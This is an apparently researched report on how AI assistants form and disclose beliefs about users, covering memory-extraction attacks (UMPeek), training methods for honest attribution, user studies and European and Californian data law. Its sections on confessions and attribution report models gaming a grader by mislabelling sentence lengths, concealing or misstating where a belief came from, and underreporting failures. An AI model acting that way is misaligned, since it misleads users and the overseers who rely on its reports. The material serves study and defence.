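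With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while the best rival attack scored 0.100. Most of this advantage came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it chose requests this way and 0.281 when it used a fixed list of about as many requests. It also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests and 20 facts that the researchers knew each service had retained, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best rival averaged 0.180.

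An auditor could use the same method to check whether the memory page a company shows its users is complete. If an assistant keeps recommending gluten-free cafés and the page contains nothing about diet, the page is missing something. Unlike an attacker, the auditor can send the same requests from an empty account to rule out recommendations the model gives everyone. About a third of UMPeek's claims were wrong in the smaller comparison, so its results are better used as leads than as findings. It also can't show whether the user told the assistant something directly or the assistant inferred it, and it misses beliefs that never affect a visible choice.

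### Invented users and model judges

The people in these benchmarks are mostly invented, because testers need to know the truth about them. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky explain that real personal records with verifiable behaviour are hard to obtain. Wu and colleagues made their users more lifelike by having them reveal facts in passing, such as mentioning a new car while asking about insurance, but someone still planted each fact for a system to find. Real users joke, share accounts and type "yes" to questions that contain a false assumption, and the source of a belief is hardest to identify in these cases.

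Language models also do much of the grading. STALE used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its judge, though the model scored only 22.4% on the test. Judging was easier because the model received an explanation of what had changed, and it agreed with people 95.8% of the time. Grading is less certain when no single answer is right. Two people who scored responses for Yang and colleagues came within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a scale from 0 to 4. A judge may also share the assistant's assumptions, as GPT-4o may have done when it rated ChatGPT's memories for Dash and colleagues.

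A tester can ask real users about the assistant's beliefs. Monteiro and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred about them, along with the messages that contributed. The baker can say whether they have the disease, but may not remember whether they ever told the assistant, and the conversation log is more reliable for that. The deletion test compares two sets of answers with the assistant's own account of them, so a tester could run it on the assistant's real memories of a consenting user without knowing whether those memories are true or relying on the user to recall what they said.

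## How can a model be trained to attribute its beliefs honestly?

A developer who can score an assistant's attributions can use the scores to train it. In *reinforcement learning*, software or another model assigns a reward to each answer the assistant writes, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the assistant learns to imitate examples. Both methods need a way to tell true attributions from plausible but false ones.

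Without such training, models mostly give generic accounts of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they behave and how they actually behaved. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their behaviour slightly better, at 0.16. The Rabbit R1's explanation of how "devices like the Rabbit R1" find a location was similarly generic.

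### Rewards for honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change this by subtracting the squared error that the Brier score averages. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

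reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *q* is the model's stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose that 17% of the users who make a certain request have coeliac disease, and the model claims that a particular one of them has it. If the model reports 17% confidence in that claim, its expected squared error is 0.17 × 0.83² + 0.83 × 0.17² = 0.14. If it reports 90%, the expected error is 0.17 × 0.1² + 0.83 × 0.9² = 0.67. For a claim that is true with probability *p* and reported with confidence *q*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

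A model rewarded only for calibration could claim that the baker is an astronaut, give this a confidence of 0%, and get a perfect score. Under RLCR, an answer with honestly stated confidence earns *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it leaves the loophole open, because an honest 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the astronaut claim earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that combining rewards for correctness and calibration works for scoring rules whose penalties are bounded.

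They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions. Each question needed two paragraphs of evidence, but they removed one or both from many of the questions. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% of the test questions right and had a calibration error of 0.37. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right and the error fell to 0.03. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

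On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. That is a clear gain, but an error of 0.21 could mean stating 80% confidence in answers that are right 59% of the time. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be true.

Answering questions with missing paragraphs is fairly similar to what an assistant does when it has seen only part of a user's life. But RLCR requires the true answers, and somebody would have to collect these for beliefs about users. RLCR's training questions were also fixed in advance, whereas a model that writes memories chooses its own claims. Rewarding it with *p*² would favour obvious claims such as "User eats food" over useful but less certain ones. A developer could avoid this by asking the model the same questions about every user, such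 as whether they have a medical reason to avoid gluten.

### Learning to update from an ideal reasoner

An assistant also has to revise its confidence as evidence arrives. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the simulated user prefers. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference. Leaving out the user with no preferences at all, this gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

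With so few possibilities, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with all 624 users equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. If someone picks a short, direct flight for $750 over cheaper ones with stops, they may care about duration, stops or both, and the program keeps all three explanations until a later choice separates them. The program recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The three small models chosen for training stayed between 36% and 38%, close to the 33% expected by chance, regardless of how many choices they were given.

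The researchers fine-tuned these models in two ways. In one, the examples always recommended the flight the user actually preferred. In the other, called *Bayesian teaching*, the examples contained the program's best guesses, many of which were wrong. Both kinds of training used only flights. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, after the final round.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
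|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The guesses probably taught more because they depended only on evidence that the assistant also had. A right answer in round one relies on knowledge of the user that nobody could have inferred from the conversation, so imitating it may teach a model to commit too early. Training memory writers on true facts about users could have the same effect. If the examples pair a single recipe request with "User has coeliac disease" whenever that is true, the model learns to infer more than the request supports.

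Web shopping was a harder test of transfer because it used descriptions of real products, for which no ideal reasoner was available. Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 people. All the systems were less accurate in this test, since people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The untrained models started well because they assumed that people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve. The trained models did improve, and they even outperformed the program they had imitated, which handled inconsistent choices less well.

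The training improved both the models' recommendations and their reports about users. When the simulated user asked the models to rate one of the user's preferences, such as the one about price, from 1 to 5, the models trained on guesses answered most accurately. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the ones the models made directly.

In a follow-up that looked inside the trained models, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma's recommendations matched the ideal reasoner's 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after training on right answers. Probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately after Bayesian teaching. The model trained on right answers also used its estimates less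 well. Giving it the Bayesian-taught model's estimates improved its recommendations, but not to that model's level, so a model evidently has to learn to act on its beliefs about a user as well as form good ones.

Neither study asked a model to say where an estimate came from. All the preferences were inferred from observed choices, so there were no stated beliefs to confuse them with.

### Deletion tests as a source of labels

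To train the model to answer the question "Did you rely on this?", a developer can use the result of a deletion test as the correct answer instead of a human label.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They trained a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer, and to what. The untrained model got both parts right 8.9% of the time, largely because it rarely predicted that removing a hint would change the answer. The trained copy got 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, reached only 58.1%, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself. The paper mentions inferred user traits as something future models could learn to describe this way.

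*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found that models could report how much weight they gave to different attributes when making a decision. Training made these reports more accurate, and the improvement extended to other kinds of decisions. An assistant with this ability might be able to tell the baker that a supposed illness counted for more than price when it chose a recipe.

However, planted hints are much simpler than the influences in a real conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier method improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions. The researchers therefore built their training examples from odd behaviour in mostly real conversations. For instance, Gemma 3 misdescribed a computer function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's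 parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained models to say whether such an edit would change the response. The models improved on conversations from a new source and on planted hints, which were not in their training data.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. This is a problem for questions like "How do you know I have coeliac disease?", which need an explanation rather than a yes or no. Software could break such a question up by asking the model, for each memory entry, whether its answer would have been different without that entry.

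Zhou and colleagues, whose deletion test showed how rarely frontier models acknowledge a user's influential suggestion, also trained models to do better. Their method, CREDIT, makes a model end each answer with a line naming what it relied on. CREDIT then runs the deletion test, corrects only that line if it is wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the resulting responses. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 (chance is 0.50). All four trained models reached at least 0.85, while no untrained frontier model exceeded 0.66.

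The training worked only when it applied to the text that users read. Another version of the model, trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, scored 0.74 there, but its final answers stayed at chance (0.50). A model trained on shuffled labels also stayed at chance, so learning to write the extra line wasn't enough. Even with CREDIT, Qwen3-8B was wrong about one time in six, mostly because it credited information that merely agreed with its answer.

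CREDIT covered suggestions, retrieved passages, results from software tools and answers from other AI systems. It transferred partly to other types of input, such as a user's claimed expertise, but training on suggestions alone made attribution worse for other types of input. A developer would therefore want to include stored memories in the training examples, which nobody appears to have tried. This would take a lot of computing, because testing each memory with four reruns means 128 extra answers per request for a user with 32 memories.

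The baker also wants to know whether the user ever mentioned having coeliac disease, and these labels don't record that. Deleting the memory "User has coeliac disease" can show only that the memory changed the recipe. To teach the model to tell whether the user said something, the developer needs conversations written so that the source of each belief is known.

### Training a model to cite the right messages

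Removing text can also teach a model which messages to cite. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by how well the cited sentences alone account for what the model wrote, compared with everything else it read:

reward = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*),

where *r* is the statement, *E* the cited sentences and *C* the full text.

The reward favours complete evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of writing "User has coeliac disease" after reading only the baker's four recipe requests, and a 1% chance after reading everything except them. Citing all four gives a reward of log(20/1) = 3.0. If the chance is 5% after reading only the latest request and 16% after reading everything else, citing only that request gives log(5/16) = −1.2.

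The reward does little to discourage padding. If the model added an irrelevant message about a holiday to the four requests, the reward would stay at about 3.0. Chuang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model to prefer high-scoring citations, which tended to be slightly longer. On one set of questions, the model learned to cite too much, and precision fell to 62.9%. They then padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences so that length no longer indicated which citation was better, and precision was 82.3%. Across five sets of documents, the corrected training raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.9.

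This reward has an advantage over asking a judge whether a citation supports a claim, because it depends on which text the model used. If the assistant concluded that the baker was ill because it had earlier written "since you have coeliac disease", the highest-scoring citation would be that remark. A user who saw the citation could tell at once what had gone wrong. The system must let the model cite its own messages, though, because otherwise the model will have to cite something the user wrote.

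### Confessions

OpenAI introduced another approach in December 2025. After answering, the model writes a second text, a *confession*, that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where someone can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained by cheating.

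They argue that this produces honesty because training favours whichever behaviour earns reward more easily. On a hard programming task, a model may have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking it earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the judge half of the time. But an honest one is easy to write and verify, and it earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time.

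In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge got worse at spotting these failures in the letters, but its accuracy on the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, because checking an admitted fault is much easier than finding one.

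The follow-up results are less encouraging for beliefs about users. Training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, but the size of the increase varied between tests. A monitor that read confessions was often worse at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer than one that read the model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues also report that models are less likely to confess to breaking a rule when they did so out of confusion than when they did so on purpose. An assistant that tells the baker "You mentioned it" is probably confused in this way. Confessions seem better suited to cases like Gemini's, where the written reasoning showed a plan to conceal the source.

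### Training the memory writer

A model can explain its beliefs truthfully more easily if its memories were well written. Several projects use reinforcement learning to train models that write memories, usually rewarding memories that help a model answer questions later. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the writer and leaves the model that reads the memories unchanged, so that a better score reflects better memories. *CMI-Mem* (2026) combines a question-answering reward with penalties for length and repetition, and gives extra weight to the type of memory that later answers use most.

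These rewards don't favour "May have coeliac disease; has asked for gluten-free recipes" over "Has coeliac disease". If the test question is which bread to recommend, both entries lead to the same answer, and the length penalty favours the shorter one. The model can therefore cut words such as "probably" and "according to her sister" without lowering its score.

*SaliMory* comes closer, with separate rewards for selecting, consolidating and recalling memories. More than 89% of its memories were factual and fewer than 20% were vague. But no published method appears to reward a memory writer for keeping the speaker, the user's wording and any hedge together. Zhan and colleagues got a large improvement just by asking models to record the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement. Models can therefore do most of this already, and training would mainly have to make them do it without being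 asked.

Such a reward would be fairly easy to build, since software can check the speaker and the quotation. A judge model would only have to decide whether the memory sounds as certain as the original wording. Inferred beliefs have no original wording to match, so the judge would need another standard for them.

### A combined recipe

A developer could combine these methods as follows. Nobody appears to have trained a model as the first and last rows describe. The other four methods have each worked on other tasks, but apparently nobody has tried them, separately or together, on an assistant's stored beliefs about users.

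| What the model learns | Training signal | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| To write a memory with its speaker, wording and hedge | Software checks the speaker and quotation; a judge checks the hedge | Untested as training; instructions alone helped |
| To state its confidence | Squared-error penalty on questions with known answers | General knowledge, maths and science |
| To revise its confidence | Imitation of an ideal reasoner | Flights, with transfer to hotels and shopping |
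| To link a belief to its evidence | Probability of the belief with and without the cited messages | Questions about long documents |
| To say which memories shaped an answer | Deletion tests | Suggestions, passages, tool results and other AI systems' answers |
| To answer "How do you know?" | Comparison with the stored record, separate from the reward for helpfulness | Untested; confessions about broken instructions are the nearest case |

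The training conversations could come from a simulated population. A developer might create 10,000 users, give 1% of them coeliac disease, and have some users with the disease and some without it ask for gluten-free bread. The developer would then know the true source of every belief and the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to it. But errors in the simulation would carry over to the assistant. If too many of the simulated users who asked for gluten-free bread had the disease, the assistant would be overconfident that real users who ask for it have the disease.

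The deletion tests should come last, because their labels describe how one version of a model behaves, and later training can change which memories affect its answers. This problem didn't arise in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the trained copy explained an original model that stayed the same. An assistant that explains its own answers would need new labels after each major round of training.

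### How the training could fail

A model could learn to hedge everything. The squared-error penalty discourages this when confidence is a number. For a belief that is true 95% of the time, the average penalty is about 0.05 for reporting 95% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. But it doesn't stop a model from reporting 95% to the software while writing "you may possibly" to the user, so the wording needs to follow from the number. Similarly, a model can play safe on attributions by admitting to every influence. Some models already admit too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 admitted to tendencies it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. CREDIT guards against this by including examples where the right answer is that the model relied on nothing.

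An assistant that cites a convenient message instead of its real reason is harder to catch. Suppose it advises against beer because it believes the baker is ill, but cites the remark "I don't drink". The remark supports the advice, so a judge that checks only for support would approve. Removing the remark would show that the assistant gives the same advice without it. But if the remark alone would also have been enough, deleting either memory would leave the advice unchanged, so a test that deletes one memory at a time would teach the model that neither reason mattered.

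If a judge decides the reward, the model may learn to write what the judge likes. The word-counting experiment is reassuring only because anyone can verify an admitted miscount. "I inferred this from your recipe requests" sounds equally candid whether or not it is true, so a judge cannot verify it from the sentence alone. As much of the reward as possible should therefore come from the comparison with stored records and the deletion tests. Developers could also test the judge on conversations in which they had planted the source of the belief.

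Honesty may also depend on the format in which the model learned it. Every CREDIT training prompt told the model to end with a line about what it relied on, and models confess in response to a request for a report. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might honestly answer the questions it gets but not disclose what nobody thought to ask about. A baker who never suspects that the assistant has formed a belief about their health won't ask for its source. Tests should include ordinary conversations that don't ask the model to report what it relied on.

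Finally, later training may undo what the model learned. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that had learned to report its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Differences in how the hardware rounded numbers were enough to change the share of failures admitted. The use of an arbitrary polite phrase was just as unstable when nothing in training determined it, but when the models had learned an explicit rule for the phrase, 19 of 20 still used it perfectly after the puzzle training.

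Feng and colleagues made failure reports much more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed puzzles, though the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. For an assistant, the more direct protection is to keep rewarding correct attribution while it learns other skills, and to repeat the attribution tests on every new version. The tests need repeating because two versions that write equally good recipes may differ widely in how often they correctly tell the baker why a recipe has no wheat.

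## What do users want to see, and what does the law require?

A company that records why its assistant believes something must still decide who may read the record and what they may do with it. Small studies have asked users what they want to see. Data protection law in Europe and California sets minimum requirements, although lawmakers wrote most of it before assistants had memories.

### Reactions to real inferences

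The most direct evidence of what users want to see comes from the Reflective Layer, a tool that Monteiro and colleagues built for *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* It reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows what a model could infer from it. Each inference has a confidence score, a sensitivity score and links back through the supporting observations to the person's messages. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored their own results and then rated 215 inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the tool had picked the rest because they were sensitive.

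On a five-point scale, participants averaged 4.3 for feeling interested and 1.7 for feeling upset, and their average comfort with an inference was 4.0. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Even a correct belief can upset the person it describes. One participant read a conclusion about her perseverance, based on messages about caregiving and coursework, and said it brought back memories of those struggles.

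Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them, giving these an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences that were unsurprising. In the interviews, 15 participants wondered how the system could have inferred such things. Evidence links show this, and participants used them to work out whether the tool had misread a message or made something up. The study can't show that links reduce discomfort, because no participant saw the inferences without them.

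Participants rated 77% of the inferences accurate, about the same share as in the email study by Shaikh and colleagues. The tool made several errors because it misunderstood why someone had written a message. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the tool concluded that they were interested in acting. A third objected, "I only asked you one time," after the tool inferred a habit from a single request.

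Participants knew they had typed these words, but they distinguished between describing themselves and getting a task done. The label "stated" doesn't capture that difference, but a link to the original message would, because a reader could see that the text was a job advertisement.

Participants thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know. Their comfort also varied with who used an inference and why. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions. The working record for the gluten-free loaf shows the source of a belief but has no field for where that belief may be sent.

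These participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people willing to run their chat history through a research tool may worry less about privacy than others. The tool also shows what a model could infer about them, which may differ from what ChatGPT believes.

### What people ask for and what they do

People who discuss memory without seeing their own profile may be more worried. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students, about ChatGPT's memory. One participant compared having a model draw conclusions about them to "running naked". Participants wanted to see what the system had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete those inferences. One participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database.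 The two studies differ in country and method, so they don't show that seeing the inferences made people calmer.

People who ask for a control in an interview may not use it. One participant complained that ChatGPT reported which memory it had updated but not which it had used in an answer, yet this person had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Others thought memory lasted only for a single conversation, so they would have had no reason to look for such a page. This fits Kay's expectation that people would seldom look at their user models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system ask the user to confirm a significant inference before storing it. That would reach users who never open the settings, though frequent questions would soon become tiresome.

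People may also underestimate how much they tell an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier sessions for some participants, a survey-based profile for others, and no personal information for a control group. Memory made no difference to how much participants thought they had disclosed, but the number of disclosures in their messages rose by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 without it.

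The researchers hadn't planned this comparison as a main test, and the difference in average disclosures (3.34 per conversation with memory, 3.04 without) narrowly missed statistical significance. Personalisation had no significant effect on regret or on how creepy people found the chatbot. However, Akbulut and colleagues personalised the models only with what participants had stated, so the trial doesn't show how people react over time to an assistant that acts on its own guesses.

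### The right to learn a source

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15*, the company must also provide "any available information as to their source" for data it didn't collect from the person. Article 14 requires the company to disclose such sources without waiting for a request. British law has the same duty in its chapter *Rights of the data subject*.

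If an assistant's maker bought the baker's health data from a broker, the baker would plainly have the right to learn the source. It is less clear whether that right applies when the assistant infers coeliac disease from the baker's own messages. The company could argue that it collected everything from the baker, so there is no other source to disclose. The baker could reply that they sent only recipe requests and that the company inferred the disease itself. Article 15 doesn't settle the dispute, so the right is weakest for inferred beliefs, whose origin is hardest to guess.

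The word "available" limits the right further, because a company that keeps no record of a source has little to disclose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one such case, in which someone asked OpenAI in June 2023 to name the third parties that had supplied their personal data. OpenAI eventually explained that it used publicly available information from the internet and that its training data wasn't indexed by person. The company searched for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The complainant had called an earlier reply unsatisfactory but didn't answer the regulator's last letter, so the regulator closed the case as resolved.

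The privacy campaign group noyb brought a similar complaint in Austria in April 2024. A public figure had asked ChatGPT for his own birthday and repeatedly got the wrong date. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and failed to disclose what data it processed, where the data came from or who received it.

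Regulators have not decided the complaint, so they haven't said whether a company may answer that it doesn't know where its model got a fact. OpenAI sent the man a reply in June 2024, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian authority concluded that September that the case wasn't for it alone to decide, and an Irish complaints unit had the case by January 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The group's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing.

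Both complaints concern what a model learned in training. A memory store is easier to search because each entry is tied to an account. But if the company never recorded which message led to an entry, it could give the same answer about the source.

### Taking data to another company

European law distinguishes between kinds of sources when people move their data. Article 20 of the GDPR lets them take data they have "provided" to one company and move it to another, if the first company processes it by consent or under a contract. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2017), written by Europe's data protection regulators, interpret "provided" to cover both what people knowingly submit and what a service records of their activity. Bird & Bird's *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines* lists activity logs and search histories as examples of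 such records. The right does not cover conclusions the company draws from this data, such as a credit score.

This resembles the division into stated, observed and inferred beliefs. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* traces a similar classification, into provided, observed, derived and inferred data, to a 2014 meeting of privacy experts at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission was less sure that the law supported the regulators' reading. Jourova (2017), the commissioner responsible, wrote to the regulators that the GDPR's negotiators had drawn no clear distinction between provided and observed data. In her account, the negotiators mainly wanted to let people move data between social networks and cloud storage services.

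Under the guidelines, the baker has the right to move their recipe requests to a new assistant, but not the conclusion "User has coeliac disease". This limit may be useful because it stops a bad guess from spreading, but the import tools from Google and Anthropic carry inferences across anyway. The guidelines also allow data to count as "provided by" the user once a new company receives it under this right. By the same reasoning, an old assistant's guess could become user-provided data when the baker pastes it into a new chat. That would be the same mistake as programming software to mark everything a user pastes as stated by the user.

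### Correcting a guess

People can also have inaccurate personal data corrected "without undue delay" under Article 16 of the GDPR and of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. "User has coeliac disease" reads as a fact, so the baker would have a strong case for having it corrected.

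A more careful record may be harder to challenge. If the store contains "The model inferred coeliac disease, with 30% confidence", the company can argue that this is accurate, because the model did infer it. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the 2017 *Nowak* case. It held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that the right to correction doesn't let the candidate fix wrong answers afterwards, because they accurately record what the candidate knew that day. The assistant uses a guess about the baker's health for a different purpose, to decide what the baker can eat now, so the baker could argue that the guess's accuracy should depend on that use.

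The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has nonetheless advised companies to label inferences in their records as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. The record should also include where the data came from and which AI system made the inference. If the inference turns out to rest on inaccurate data, the company should note that. This is close to the working record for the gluten-free loaf, except that the ICO doesn't ask for a link to each message.

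Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the data protection rules on automated decisions, but the amended text of *Rights of the data subject* still includes people's right to learn the source of their personal data. In December 2025 the European Commission concluded that British data protection remained essentially equivalent to the EU's, according to Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2026).

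The table summarises how the European rules apply to a user's data.

| Right | Stated | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| See it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learn its source | Only if it came from someone else | Only if it came from someone else | Unclear if based on the user's own messages |
| Correct it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a company may defend a record marked as a guess |
| Take it to another company | Yes | Yes, under the regulators' guidelines | No |

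California's law is clearer about inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts them as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to see the inferences a company generated itself, though the company needn't reveal trade secrets about how it made them. Californians can also ask for corrections and for the categories of sources a company used. But the baker couldn't tell from a category such as "information you provided" which messages led to the belief.

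Neither system tests whether a company had good enough grounds for an inference. Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a test for this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It would cover high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify treating that kind of data as evidence, drawing that inference for that purpose, and trusting the data and method to be accurate. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

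The baker's recipe requests seem an acceptable basis for choosing recipes, but not for setting an insurance premium. The method would fail the third condition if it treated a 17% chance of coeliac disease as a fact. A company could hardly make this case without a record of its evidence and confidence, so the proposal, which has not become law, depends on provenance more than current law does.

The law has moved a little in this direction for important decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used to assess her. California has also approved rules that will let people ask how automated systems reached significant decisions about them, such as those on jobs or loans. Neither the ruling nor the rules would cover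 a minor choice like leaving wheat out of a recipe.

European law may also become weaker. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns that the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, would alter the definition of personal data, on which all these rights depend. noyb's *AI*, an article about a leaked document, reports that Ireland, which holds the EU Council's presidency, has proposed giving AI companies' interests more weight against people's rights. Both descriptions come from noyb, which opposes the plans, and the plans could still change.

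### The case against writing inferences down

A stronger right to see inferences would not help users who don't want those inferences recorded at all. A stored guess about someone's health can reach people they never meant to tell. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Information can also leak by accident, as in March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Courts can also demand records. In 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted.

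Companies can sell inferences too. noyb describes Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that compiles reports on people from online sources and sells them to anyone. The reports include AI-generated lists of supposed personality traits. People who ask for their own report have to pay for it, although European law entitles them to their data for free.

A written conclusion is also easier to misuse than the messages behind it. An insurer that obtained a million chat histories would have to analyse them to find customers who might have coeliac disease. If every profile had a field for the disease, a simple search would be enough. A confidence score makes the search more useful, because the insurer could raise the price for everyone above 0.2. Better calibration would make the score more useful still to the insurer. People may also mistake a score of 0.3 for a measurement, when it is a model's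 estimate from four recipe requests.

The opposing argument is that a model can still make an inference that is left out of the store. The studies of film and salary recommendations found that cues in a conversation changed the advice without any stored belief. Information that exists only inside a model can also be hard to correct. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the wrong birthday in answers to certain prompts but couldn't correct it. A baker can delete "User has coeliac disease" from a list, but can't delete a conclusion that the model draws again each time it reads the recipe requests.

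Those requests also weaken the privacy case. Anyone who obtains a chat history that still contains them can have a model repeat the inference. Leaving out the conclusion makes misuse slower and more expensive, which matters for a search across millions of people but does little to protect one person when an opponent in court is reading their chats. Deleting the requests too would protect the baker better, but the assistant would then forget what the baker had asked for.

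A system can also show an inference without storing it. The assistant could write "I've left out wheat because you've asked for gluten-free recipes before", link to those requests and store nothing new. The baker would see the assumption when it mattered and could correct it. But the assistant would have to store the correction to avoid repeating the mistake, and the baker's remark about their sister is health information about someone else.

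### Leaving out sensitive inferences

A company could instead store most inferences but never those about subjects such as health, religion or sexuality. Claude and ChatGPT both have such rules, although about a third of the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had health information in ChatGPT's saved memories.

The boundary of such a rule is hard to draw because ordinary facts can reveal sensitive ones. In a complaint from December 2025, noyb argues that data on a man's use of the gay dating app Grindr deserves special protection because TikTok could infer his sexual orientation from it. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that reveals sensitive information indirectly can have the same protection as data that reveals it directly. An entry such as "Never suggest ordinary bread" may indicate coeliac disease almost as clearly as the diagnosis would. But a filter strict enough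 to catch every such entry would also remove instructions that keep users with allergies safe.

Monteiro and colleagues found that banning whole categories of inferences would poorly match users' wishes. Participants were less comfortable with the AI company using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than about their interests (4.17), but ratings varied a lot within each category. The researchers suggest restricting some categories by default and letting users override the restriction.

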